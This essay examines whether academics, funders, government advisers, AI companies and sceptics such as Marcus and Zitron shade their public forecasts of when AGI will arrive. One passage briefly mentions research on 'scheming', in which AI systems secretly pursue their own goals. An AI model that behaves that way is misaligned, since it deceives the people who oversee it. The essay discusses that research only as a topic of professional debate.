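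She also described how groups normally respond to possible danger. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and someone gets up to look. Each remark makes the next slightly easier. Researchers who don't want to look like feverish techno-optimists can still wonder aloud whether image recognition might be misused, and go a little further next time if colleagues take it well. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA experiments grew this way, without any single event that settled the matter. Embarrassment would slow this process but not stop it, and the delay could keep academics' public dates late for years.

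A small change in one researcher's willingness to speak can change what a whole field says publicly. Suppose ten researchers all privately expect AGI within fifteen years. One will say so regardless, a second will say so after one colleague has, a third after two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent, even though their private forecasts are the same. Public opinion in a field can therefore look settled for a long time and then change quickly, with little change in what anyone believes.

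Grace's third objection was that embarrassment about seeming afraid may not be why people fail to react. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people reacted less to an emergency when they knew others could see it too, even though the others could not see how they responded. Embarrassment can't easily explain that. Grace also noted that many actions unrelated to fear feel just as difficult in public, such as wearing a cape, or dancing when nobody else is. People may simply dislike standing out. When Grace asked people on Twitter whether they felt judged more often for taking too many precautions or too few, "too many" was the more common answer, but a decent share said "too few".

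A fear of seeming alarmist always pushes forecasts later, whereas a dislike of standing out pushes them towards whatever date is usual among the forecaster's colleagues. That dislike would lengthen forecasts in a computer science department where everyone says 2060 and shorten them in an AI safety office where everyone says 2030.

The students in the smoke experiment also differed from forecasters who give later dates than they believe. Those who had done nothing said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been saving face. But if they were sincere, the calm of others changed what they believed as well as what they did, and an anonymous survey of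 academics would not remove that kind of influence.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people can be less likely to help when others are present. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* cites a review of 105 studies. But the podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video footage from several countries, which found that someone usually intervenes in real fights, and that this is more likely when more people are present. Each person may be more hesitant in a crowd, even though someone in it is more likely to act. The academic equivalent would be a field in which most people keep quiet about early dates but a few always speak up, and AI has always had people who do.

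### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, one of the scientists on Krakovna's list, later wrote the most detailed account by a leading academic of resisting an early date, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He recalled that he had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". By the time he wrote the essay, his estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

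He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI, and had understood the argument without absorbing what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to need new methods. He had also been working for over two years on an approach that might close the remaining gap.

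Bengio attributed the difficulty to self-image. Researchers want to believe that they are doing good, so it is painful to think that their work might be greatly destructive, and they look for reassuring arguments. One such argument was that human-level AI was far away and would probably be very different from current systems, so there was little point in designing safety measures for it. This fits the reluctance to think about responsibility that Kulveit described in 2019. Fear of seeming alarmist to colleagues plays almost no part in Bengio's account, and he doesn't say that he kept a shorter timeline to himself.

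His account is therefore a fairly good example of motivated reasoning but a poor example of shading. Even the motivated reasoning is uncertain, because he was writing mainly about how he had treated the risks. He changed his date in response to new systems, and a researcher with no emotional resistance might also have said "decades" in 2019 and "5 to 20 years" in 2023.

The essay gives a clear example of scientific caution from the history of nuclear physics. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that one was possible. According to his colleague Leo Szilard, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. They might have agreed about the probability and still said very different things in public.

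Climate science offers a closer parallel, because its researchers have made many forecasts that others can now check. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had underpredicted some key effects of warming more often than they had overpredicted them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", and suggested that norms such as restraint and dispassion lead scientists to treat the less alarming estimate as the more careful one. If AI researchers have the same habit, they would tend to give later dates even if they didn't fear any particular colleague's reaction. The parallel is limited, because climate scientists had opponents who regularly accused them of alarmism, while an early date for AI can sound like either a warning or a sales pitch.

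### Guessing what colleagues believe

If researchers hide early dates from one another, surveys should show pluralistic ignorance, with researchers underestimating how many of their colleagues expect early dates. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 participants in February and March 2025 to estimate the chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2040. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Participants then guessed the median answer among other experts in their own group, and the researchers paid them partly according to the accuracy of these guesses.

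| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts guessed 18 points too low, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from expressing short digital-mind timelines, making those timelines seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that participants may have believed that they had special insight, or that their peers were generally too conservative. Another possibility they give is that the survey attracted people with short timelines and participants did not allow for this when they guessed. An AI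 researcher who pictured a typical colleague rather than a typical respondent could have guessed 32% even if nobody had hidden their views.

The other groups make the social-pressure explanation less convincing. The philosophers, scientists and social scientists were almost exactly right about one another, although academic norms of caution should affect them as much as anyone. The forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated their peers' confidence, though there were only seven of them. If pressure explains the gap among the AI experts, it must come from something specific to AI research and policy, such as the memory of the AI winters.

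The question was also about digital minds rather than AGI. Most participants thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI, so someone who gave a 50% chance of digital minds by 2040 probably expected AGI by then too. But the AI experts may have misjudged how many of their colleagues think a computer could be conscious, rather than when those colleagues expect AGI. A researcher might be comfortable predicting AGI by 2030 but reluctant to discuss machine consciousness, which is an awkward subject in its own right.

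Researchers could test this better by asking a random sample of academics for their AGI timelines and telling half of them that their answers would appear under their names. If the named half gave later dates on average, that would be direct evidence that academics shift their public estimates later. If the researchers also asked everyone to guess the anonymous average, they could see whether academics misjudge one another's timelines. Nobody seems to have done this for AGI.

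### Can alarm be good for a university?

One participant in the 2019 debate thought that academics had even more reason than businesses to exaggerate the danger of AI, rather than play it down. In this participant's view, universities and think tanks sell knowledge, so they become more valuable when a new technology seems to offer great opportunities and great risks and everyone needs guidance. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) similarly observed that many researchers were willing to warn about AI, and that some did so in the hope of revenue.

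The argument is plausible for warnings about danger, but an academic can think AI is dangerous without expecting AGI soon. A law professor who advises governments on deepfakes benefits if people worry about AI, and can still put AGI in 2080. An early date might be unwelcome, because it draws attention to what Schneier on Security describes as far-future risks that sound like science fiction, and away from problems that chatbots are already causing. An academic who is alarmed about present-day AI but dismisses early AGI can be in demand as an adviser and keep the respect of sceptical colleagues.

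For academics who study the risks of AGI itself, a near date makes their work more urgent. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which aims to make AI act in accordance with human values. Most organisations in the field therefore rely on donors who worry about transformative AI, and some of that money goes to universities. These academics probably have a financial incentive to give earlier dates. They were a small minority in 2019, so this incentive does little to contradict what Krakovna and Christiano said about the profession as a whole.

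### Does the stigma survive in 2026?

The pressure on academics to avoid seeming alarmist has clearly weakened. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio, both on Krakovna's list of scientists who had said AGI was far off, began to warn about AI in public. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Andy Matuschak quotes him as saying that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that the reason was an "unexpected acceleration". That May, according to the podcast Obsolete, hundreds of AI researchers and other notable figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a professor who raised the subject after that shared the concern with many respected people.

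David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. By late 2025, Saphra was calling safety research a "super, super hot topic". Students had become interested too, and applications to one training programme for alignment researchers had risen about twentyfold in three years.

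These events fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected that it would become acceptable to say AGI might be ten years away only once the signs were blatant, "very soon before the end". But Bengio gave a range that began at five years in August 2023, and more than three years later forecasters still disagree by decades. Acceptance came gradually, helped by impressive systems and by a few eminent people who spoke first. Yudkowsky could still fairly argue that 2023 was "very soon before the end" if AGI arrives within the next year or two.

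It is now respectable to say that AI is dangerous, but predicting AGI soon can still count against the person who does it. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that criticised research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. The paper raised concerns about bias and groupthink, partly because most of the studies came from a small, tight-knit community whose members had argued that AGI was a near-term possibility. The concern is reasonable, but a young academic who reads it will learn that predicting AGI soon can make reviewers trust their experiments less.

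The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives little evidence that the remaining stigma makes forecasts much later. Its expert panel's median year for AGI was only three years later than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters as a group have no academic colleagues to impress, so a strong academic pressure toward late dates should have produced a larger gap. The comparison is rough, because the panel included people from industry and policy as well as academics, and superforecasters may be cautious themselves.

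Academic forecasts could also stay late after the stigma has gone, because people who expect AGI soon have a reason to leave academia. A doctorate takes years, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo told Transformer that this is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. If such people move to companies and non-profits, those who remain in universities will have later timelines on average, even if they all give their honest views.

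## Do funders, companies and officials have reasons to speak of distant dates?

A professor who predicts AGI soon mainly risks looking foolish, but a funder, company or government adviser also has to consider how people will act on the prediction. An early date from any of them might draw investors into AI or persuade legislators to regulate it. Either possibility can be a reason to give a later date than they believe, or to say nothing.

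### Secrecy about short timelines

In December 2025 Yudkowsky opened a long online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, by asking for evidence against his view that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had let badly reasoned long timelines control its funding. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that openness would convince others that it was important to get involved in AI without convincing them that the risk was high.

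Someone who warns that AGI could arrive in ten years and could be catastrophic may convince an investor that it could come that soon but not that it could be dangerous. That investor would have an excellent reason to fund an AI company, and the funding would bring AGI closer. People who worry about this might hide an early forecast even if nobody would mock them for it.

Unlike the academics' recollections, this account describes deliberate concealment. But it is one person's memory after seven years, and it is hard for others to check because the event was confidential. The hosts also may not have had early medians. If they gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and had a median of 2045, they could have honestly told the public "2045" while leaving out the 15% chance, which worried them most.

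Some well-connected people expected AGI fairly soon. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which participants drew curves of their probability of AGI over time, without seeing one another's. Ord later reported eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that many people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Neither said that anyone had concealed these views. But a member of the public who relied on the eminent scientists Krakovna listed in 2019 would have thought AGI was much further away.

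Participants in the 2019 debate over Taylor's essay had argued about whether such secrecy was justified. The one who worried that a rival might combine two techniques compared the situation to the question of whether nuclear weapons were possible, which scientists had good reason not to discuss openly. This participant still thought private discussion was much better than none, because someone present might know that others had already tried the combination and failed.

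The participant who wanted forecasters to publish their probabilities replied that secrecy also does harm. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong if nobody outside their circle checks their reasoning, and they may then choose the wrong projects. They also waste time rediscovering colleagues' arguments, and other AI researchers have less reason to trust them. Revealing a secret argument does less harm if the argument is likely to be wrong.

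Publishing only a probability would not have satisfied the hosts of the 2018 talk, however, because they feared the effect of the date itself.

Another participant thought it reasonable to hide technical details but not strategy. On this view, hiding strategy makes sense only if the public is better off with worse beliefs about AI, and anyone who thinks so should give the public a good argument for it. The participant who had defended secrecy answered that a strategy can reveal details, and gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The official claim that the Shuttle would save money didn't make sense, so the Soviet Union assumed it had a secret use and built a copy to be ready. If there had been a secret use, Soviet engineers might have found it just by asking what the Americans knew.

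They also disagreed about how far to trust someone who claims that their reason for a forecast is too dangerous to share openly. Suppose Alice has such a reason and Bob doubts her. She could explain it to Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol could tell Bob whether the danger is real. One participant thought that anyone who refused to do this deserved to lose some reputation. Another thought that penalising Alice for keeping quiet would punish her for knowing something, and might discourage her from doing the research at all.

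A participant in the 2025 discussion wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't make public. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the string, but anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation to check that it hasn't changed. An adviser could have written "median 2032" in 2018, published the hash, and revealed the document in 2026. The document would also need some random text, so that nobody could discover the forecast by hashing every plausible year.

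Hashes would let people measure shading after the fact. They would not have helped anyone who needed the forecast in 2018, and a forecaster could cheat by publishing ten hashes and revealing only the document whose forecast turned out right.

The case for keeping short timelines secret is weaker now that AI companies tell investors to expect AGI soon. In the 2025 discussion, one participant argued that people who believe timelines are short should say so loudly, so that others can act with appropriate urgency and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, openly lists a managing director for "Short Timelines Special Projects".

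### Did Open Philanthropy want a respectable answer?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050. Yudkowsky (2025) accepts that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest, but thinks they failed to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their timelines, which would be motivated reasoning rather than shading. One of Scott Alexander's readers similarly suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer in advance, so that if one input had pointed to an earlier date, Cotra would have adjusted another to keep the result sounding reasonable.

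*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) traces most of the error to one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra's forecast had effective computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If those rates stayed constant, a trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual one.

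Alexander told the reader that looking into the error had made him less inclined to believe the charge, because Cotra had used the only suitable study then available. The study implied an improvement of about 68% a year, but she openly chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Even at the study's rate, the trillionfold increase would have taken about 18 years, so her adjustment explains only about a third of the ten-year gap.

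The reader replied that Cotra had later shortened her timeline by making about five changes to the model, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore had other inputs to adjust. Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Social pressure could therefore have affected her result, but this does not show that it did, since almost any model with so many uncertain inputs can be adjusted to give a different date.

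The funder's grants are evidence that it also planned for dates before 2050. One reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* estimated that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AGI and higher risk, where many staff thought they could make more difference. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the work from 2016 to 2022, recalled spending significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and the second figure was enough for him to act urgently.

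Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought that funders who tell applicants AGI is probably many years away will mostly get papers that do more harm than good. The grants show that a funder with a late median forecast can still prepare for early AGI, but they can't show how its staff arrived at that forecast.

### Distant dates as an argument against regulation

Kulveit's list of pressures included fear of regulation, and arguments about regulation often depend on a date. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that if AGI were three years away, governments could justify nearly anything to get there first, including nationalising AI laboratories, restricting foreign researchers or banning certain large models. The contributor thought AGI was further off and that policymakers therefore had time to prepare. This argument is reasonable, because the best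 policy depends partly on the date. But people who dislike such measures for other reasons also have a motive to favour arguments for a late date.

Advisers to President Trump have made some of the most prominent statements of this kind. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He said the leading models were performing about equally well, repeatedly overtaking one another and specialising in different skills, whereas the "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent.

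Sacks gave no date for AGI, and his evidence was mostly about whether one model would pull far ahead. Several companies could reach AGI within months of one another, so close competition is little evidence of when the first will reach it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change."

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing on Twitter that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". But "imminent" is vague, and someone who expected AGI in 2032 could have agreed with him. Governments can take years to write and enforce rules, so expecting AGI in 2032 would be a poor reason to postpone them. Expecting it several decades from now would be a much better reason, but the fact that AGI did not arrive by 2025 is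 little evidence that it is that far away.

Both men had something to gain from a distant date. The administration wanted fewer rules for AI, and in January 2026 Fortune described Sacks as equating calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the race for AI dominance. Sacks was also a technology investor. Krishnan had been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and had focused on AI and crypto investments, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*.

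### Benefiting from a claim and making it for the benefit

It is easy to show that an official benefits from a claim, but much harder to show that the official makes it for that reason. Suppose that 60 of 100 officials who oppose regulation sincerely think AGI is far off and say so. The other 40 privately expect it soon, but half of them say it is far off because that helps their case. Even though the incentive leads half of those 40 to hide their beliefs, 60 of the 80 officials who give a distant date are sincere, so a listener who called any one of the 80 insincere would be wrong three times out of four.

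Some of the 60 may have reached their view through motivated reasoning. An official's later career can hint at whether this happened. Sacks had left the post by June 2026, yet Fortune reported that he was criticising a proposal for the government to take stakes in AI companies and warning against nationalisation. His dislike of state control evidently did not depend on his job. That dislike could make arguments for a late date more attractive to him without any dishonesty, but so could his investments.

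A more useful test is whether officials change their position when the evidence changes, especially when the new evidence is unwelcome. Sacks wrote his post two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, so he had a recent reason to doubt a rapid take-off. Krishnan also reacted to evidence of a sort. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and others, had described AGI arriving in 2027, and one of its creators later moved the date back. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes Krishnan as angry at having been misled. But a person who wanted a late date would have welcomed both developments, so we can't tell from either one whether the officials were updating honestly or engaging in motivated reasoning.

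President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term. But according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, his administration moved back towards testing in 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos proved very good at exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to the model instead of about 50. The administration's opposition to safety rules was therefore not fixed, but the change doesn't reveal much about its timelines, because officials can worry about cyberattacks next month whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060.

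### What companies tell investors

AI companies have the most to lose from strict rules. But they also have the funding motive that Taylor described, and a distant date could put investors off. The leading companies have mostly given early dates. Anthropic officially predicted AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

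Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that by August 2025 Altman was calling "AGI" an unhelpful term. A company that drops the word can keep promising investors rapid progress without giving legislators a date to worry about. But Altman may have been right about the term, since definitions of AGI vary so much. He may also have wanted to lower expectations after GPT-5. He could have had any of these reasons without moving his own forecast later.

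Financial interest alone does not determine what executives say in public. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, and Anthropic both make money when customers spend more on AI. Yet Fortune (2025) described an increasingly heated dispute about AI's future between their chief executives, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei.

Comparing what a company tells investors and legislators in the same month would be a good way to check whether it shades its timelines to suit its audience. If its executives described AGI as near on shareholder calls and as remote in testimony, new evidence would be unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers would first have to check that both statements used the same definition of AGI.

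Companies can also oppose regulation while predicting that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that claims of near AGI give governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects people's lives. If AGI is close and China might build it first, a company can present any rule that slows American firms as a danger to the country. This argument also appeals to investors, so an early date may be the better choice for a company that wants both money and light regulation.

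## Do sceptics' careers depend on slow progress?

Sceptics argue in public that people overstate AI progress or that AGI is far off. Like AI companies, they may make money from what the public expects of AI. If AGI arrived in 2028, a sceptic could lose paying readers, the case for a rival technology or a reputation for seeing through hype.

### Readers who pay for criticism

Ed Zitron argues in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that the AI industry is a bubble and that its products have little use. In an early note to readers, *thank you*, he counted about 49,250 subscribers, and the newsletter's site now offers advertisers an audience of 105,000. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) advertises a premium edition at $70 a year. If, for illustration, 5% of that 105,000 paid for it, they would bring in about $370,000 a year. Talking Biz News quotes a profile saying that iHeartRadio owns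 and produces his podcast. He also has a book with Penguin Random House, due in late 2026 according to Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech*.

Many people would like AI to turn out to be unimportant. A forum user commenting on *A bear case*, a post about AI progress, thought that more people want language models to matter less than want them to matter more, especially among the general public. Longreads says Zitron offers a "seductive promise of some great comeuppance for the industry". A reader who subscribes for that promise may not renew after an article saying that AGI could arrive in 2030, so the writer has a financial reason not to publish one.

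In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) denies having "some hidden agenda or bias toward doom" and says he dislikes the industry's financial waste and environmental damage. He has called his newsletter "a kind of side project" because he runs a public relations firm during the day. Most of the firm's clients are technology companies, including some in AI, so part of his income may depend on the industry doing well. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, quotes a WIRED profile in which Zitron said the firm had not lost any business over his attacks on AI.

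Demand for criticism can also distort public debate without changing any sceptic's mind. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recommends the blogger whitequark for well-reasoned arguments against AI, but notes that whitequark has a much smaller audience than Zitron. Nick Heer complains in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that popular media keep choosing Zitron as their AI sceptic when better-qualified and more sober critics are available. If producers book the most emphatic guest, the public hears a more extreme view than the typical sceptic holds.

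Writers who are enthusiastic about AI also have an audience. Luu guesses that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes in a measured style about using AI, has more readers among programmers than Zitron does. Willison seems to live on sponsorship, so a writer can make a living without predicting that AI will fail, though probably not from the same readers.

### A different way to build AI

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised AI from inside the field. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *It's almost tragic* that Marcus co-founded the AI company Geometric Intelligence in 2014. Uber bought it in 2016. Marcus left shortly afterwards and worked at other AI start-ups. He has also written books critical of AI, including *Rebooting AI* and *Taming Silicon Valley*.

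Marcus thinks researchers should combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he complained that venture capitalists wanted to invest only in large language models and that there was "no oxygen left for anything else". If language models disappointed investors, some of that money might go to the hybrid systems he favours.

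Marcus's doubts are much older than this commercial interest, however, which he acquired in 2014. He wrote about neural networks in a 1992 monograph on how children acquire language, and in 1998 he described what he still considers their main weakness. The financial interest can't have caused his doubts, although it could make them harder to give up.

The same applies to Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing world models, AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun had said by 2019 that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines", when he was a leading advocate of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. He also once challenged Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". He later added that a critic doesn't need to propose an alternative, but can't claim credit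 for a solution without one.

People who back a rival method have a reason to say that language models will fail, but not necessarily that AGI is far off. Someone raising money for a hybrid system might well want investors to believe that it could produce AGI in five years. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor and a friend of Marcus, said in 2019 that Marcus tended to speak "rosily of nearish-term AGI" and of progress towards it, while Lipton was more sceptical. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". So backing a rival method probably makes sceptics too pessimistic about language models, but it could make their AGI dates earlier or later.

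### Scepticism as a professional strategy

Sarah Constantin, the deep learning practitioner who warned of a public backlash in the 2019 debate over Taylor's essay, also described several ways professionals were preparing for the loss of funding that would follow. One was to become known as an AI sceptic while staying in the AI business. When funding collapsed, the sceptic's company would seem to offer AI that even a critic trusts, so it would be more likely to survive.

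Constantin gave Marcus as her example of this strategy, and LeCun as an example of someone defending the field's credibility, but she didn't accuse either of dishonesty. She thought both said true things and chose which ones to stress. A critic who accurately reports every failure of a new model but leaves out its successes can lead readers to expect a much later date without giving a dishonest forecast.

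Her account is an interpretation by a colleague in the field and includes no evidence of what Marcus intended. The strategy would also have had little success so far. Investors put far more money into language models after 2019, and according to Marcus, little was left for the alternatives.

Six years later, Constantin appears to have admitted being too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, since the writer of the admission refers to "the public figures I named". The writer also thought that those figures no longer said only true things, and blamed polarisation. The correction was more about AI's usefulness than the date of AGI, but the writer had once had a professional reason to be cautious about the technology.

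### What would a reversal cost?

Luu quotes the writer Michał Zalewski on how a provocative claim can bring attention, which encourages stronger claims, until the opinion becomes "an identity, a personal brand". Suppose a sceptic has 5,000 readers paying $70 a year, and half would cancel if the sceptic announced that AGI was likely by 2030. Changing position would cost $175,000 a year, and the sceptic would also have to explain a lot of old articles. The sceptic would therefore have a strong incentive to engage in motivated reasoning and keep finding the evidence for 2030 unconvincing.

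Public figures can hold on to failed predictions for a long time. Luu cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation. India's food production rose sharply instead, yet in 2015 Ehrlich said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Ehrlich predicted an early disaster, not slow progress, so the example shows that reputation can protect any dramatic forecast.

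Other people have changed their minds about AI in public without obvious harm to their careers. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits "bungling" his judgement of people who took AI seriously in 2015. He had thought their focus on it was a bad bet. In 2026 Patel abandoned a well-known argument for longer timelines. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, moved in the other direction. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell, Schmidt had helped spread the idea in Washington that AGI was close. In August 2025 Schmidt co-wrote an article saying it was uncertain how soon AGI could arrive.

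None of these people made their living mainly from scepticism, so a reversal probably hurt them less than it would hurt Zitron. Matthews and Patel could even write something worth reading about changing their minds.

### Marcus's scorecard

Looking back on 2025, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct. AGI had not arrived, despite forecasts by Elon Musk and others. He also noted that GPT-5 was underwhelming and still made things up, that AI agents were unreliable, and that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit.

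Anyone can check that AGI did not arrive in 2025, but several of the other claims require judgment, and Marcus graded them himself. He wrote that "many would agree" that scaling (training bigger models on more data) had reached diminishing returns. Many people could agree with that even if scaling was still working well. The predictions also overlap. If language models stay unreliable, agents built on them will probably be unreliable too and customers may pay less for them, so one correct assumption can produce several correct predictions. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* includes Marcus, although it also includes Transformer's own staff.

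Marcus's best-known success is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. He was right and Musk was wrong, but most people with short timelines would have made the same prediction as Marcus. Suppose that at the start of 2025 one forecaster has a median of 2030 and another has a median of 2060, and that each thinks the yearly chance of AGI is constant. The first should give about an 87% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2025 (0.5^(1/5)), and the second about 98% (0.5^(1/35)). An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should be only about 53% confident in the second after a year without AGI.

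Marcus made about half a dozen predictions for 2026, and most look good so far. He said AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and 2026 is almost over. He expected humanoid robots for the home to be "all demo and very little product". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, but that was a proof of concept in a factory. He also expected AI to become an issue in the US midterm elections for the first time. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, data centres' effect on utility bills, and children's use of chatbots.

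Marcus's financial forecast is harder to score. He thought people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence. But he also allowed for valuations to rise before they fell, which makes the forecast difficult to refute. In November 2026 Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls. That fits a peak in 2025 or one that hasn't come yet.

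Marcus's reasons for his forecasts have held up less well than the forecasts themselves. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he reproduces a passage from summer 2025 arguing that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He listed basic failures in chess, planning and causal reasoning, and said that the risk from AGI would matter only if AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists. He saw no evidence of this except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding". About a year later, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, which is not menial work.

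Marcus has a partial answer. In the same passage, he said that language models do well in subjects where a computer can check large numbers of practice answers, and mathematics is ideal for that. Success in such subjects needn't carry over to running a laboratory or a household. But he also said that models had reached the level of an apprentice in these subjects, and they passed that level very quickly.

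### Luu's review of Zitron

Dan Luu, a software engineer who had earlier checked the records of well-known futurists, checked Zitron's in 2026. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped unfalsifiable predictions and items that ChatGPT had misread, scored only predictions whose outcome was already known, and concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". Luu works for neither an AI lab nor a company whose main business is supplying them, and owns shares in AI companies mainly through index funds.

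The method has some weaknesses. ChatGPT may have picked Zitron's most quotable claims, which are probably bolder than his average claim, and Luu was the only judge. Luu expected the review to contain errors, and corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. But Luu did not count every apparent failure against Zitron. A Reddit user had claimed that Zitron wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu left the prediction out because it was almost certain to come true.

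Many of Zitron's claims are about business. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared those claims with the companies' results.

| Company | Revenue growth in 2024 | In 2025 | In the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

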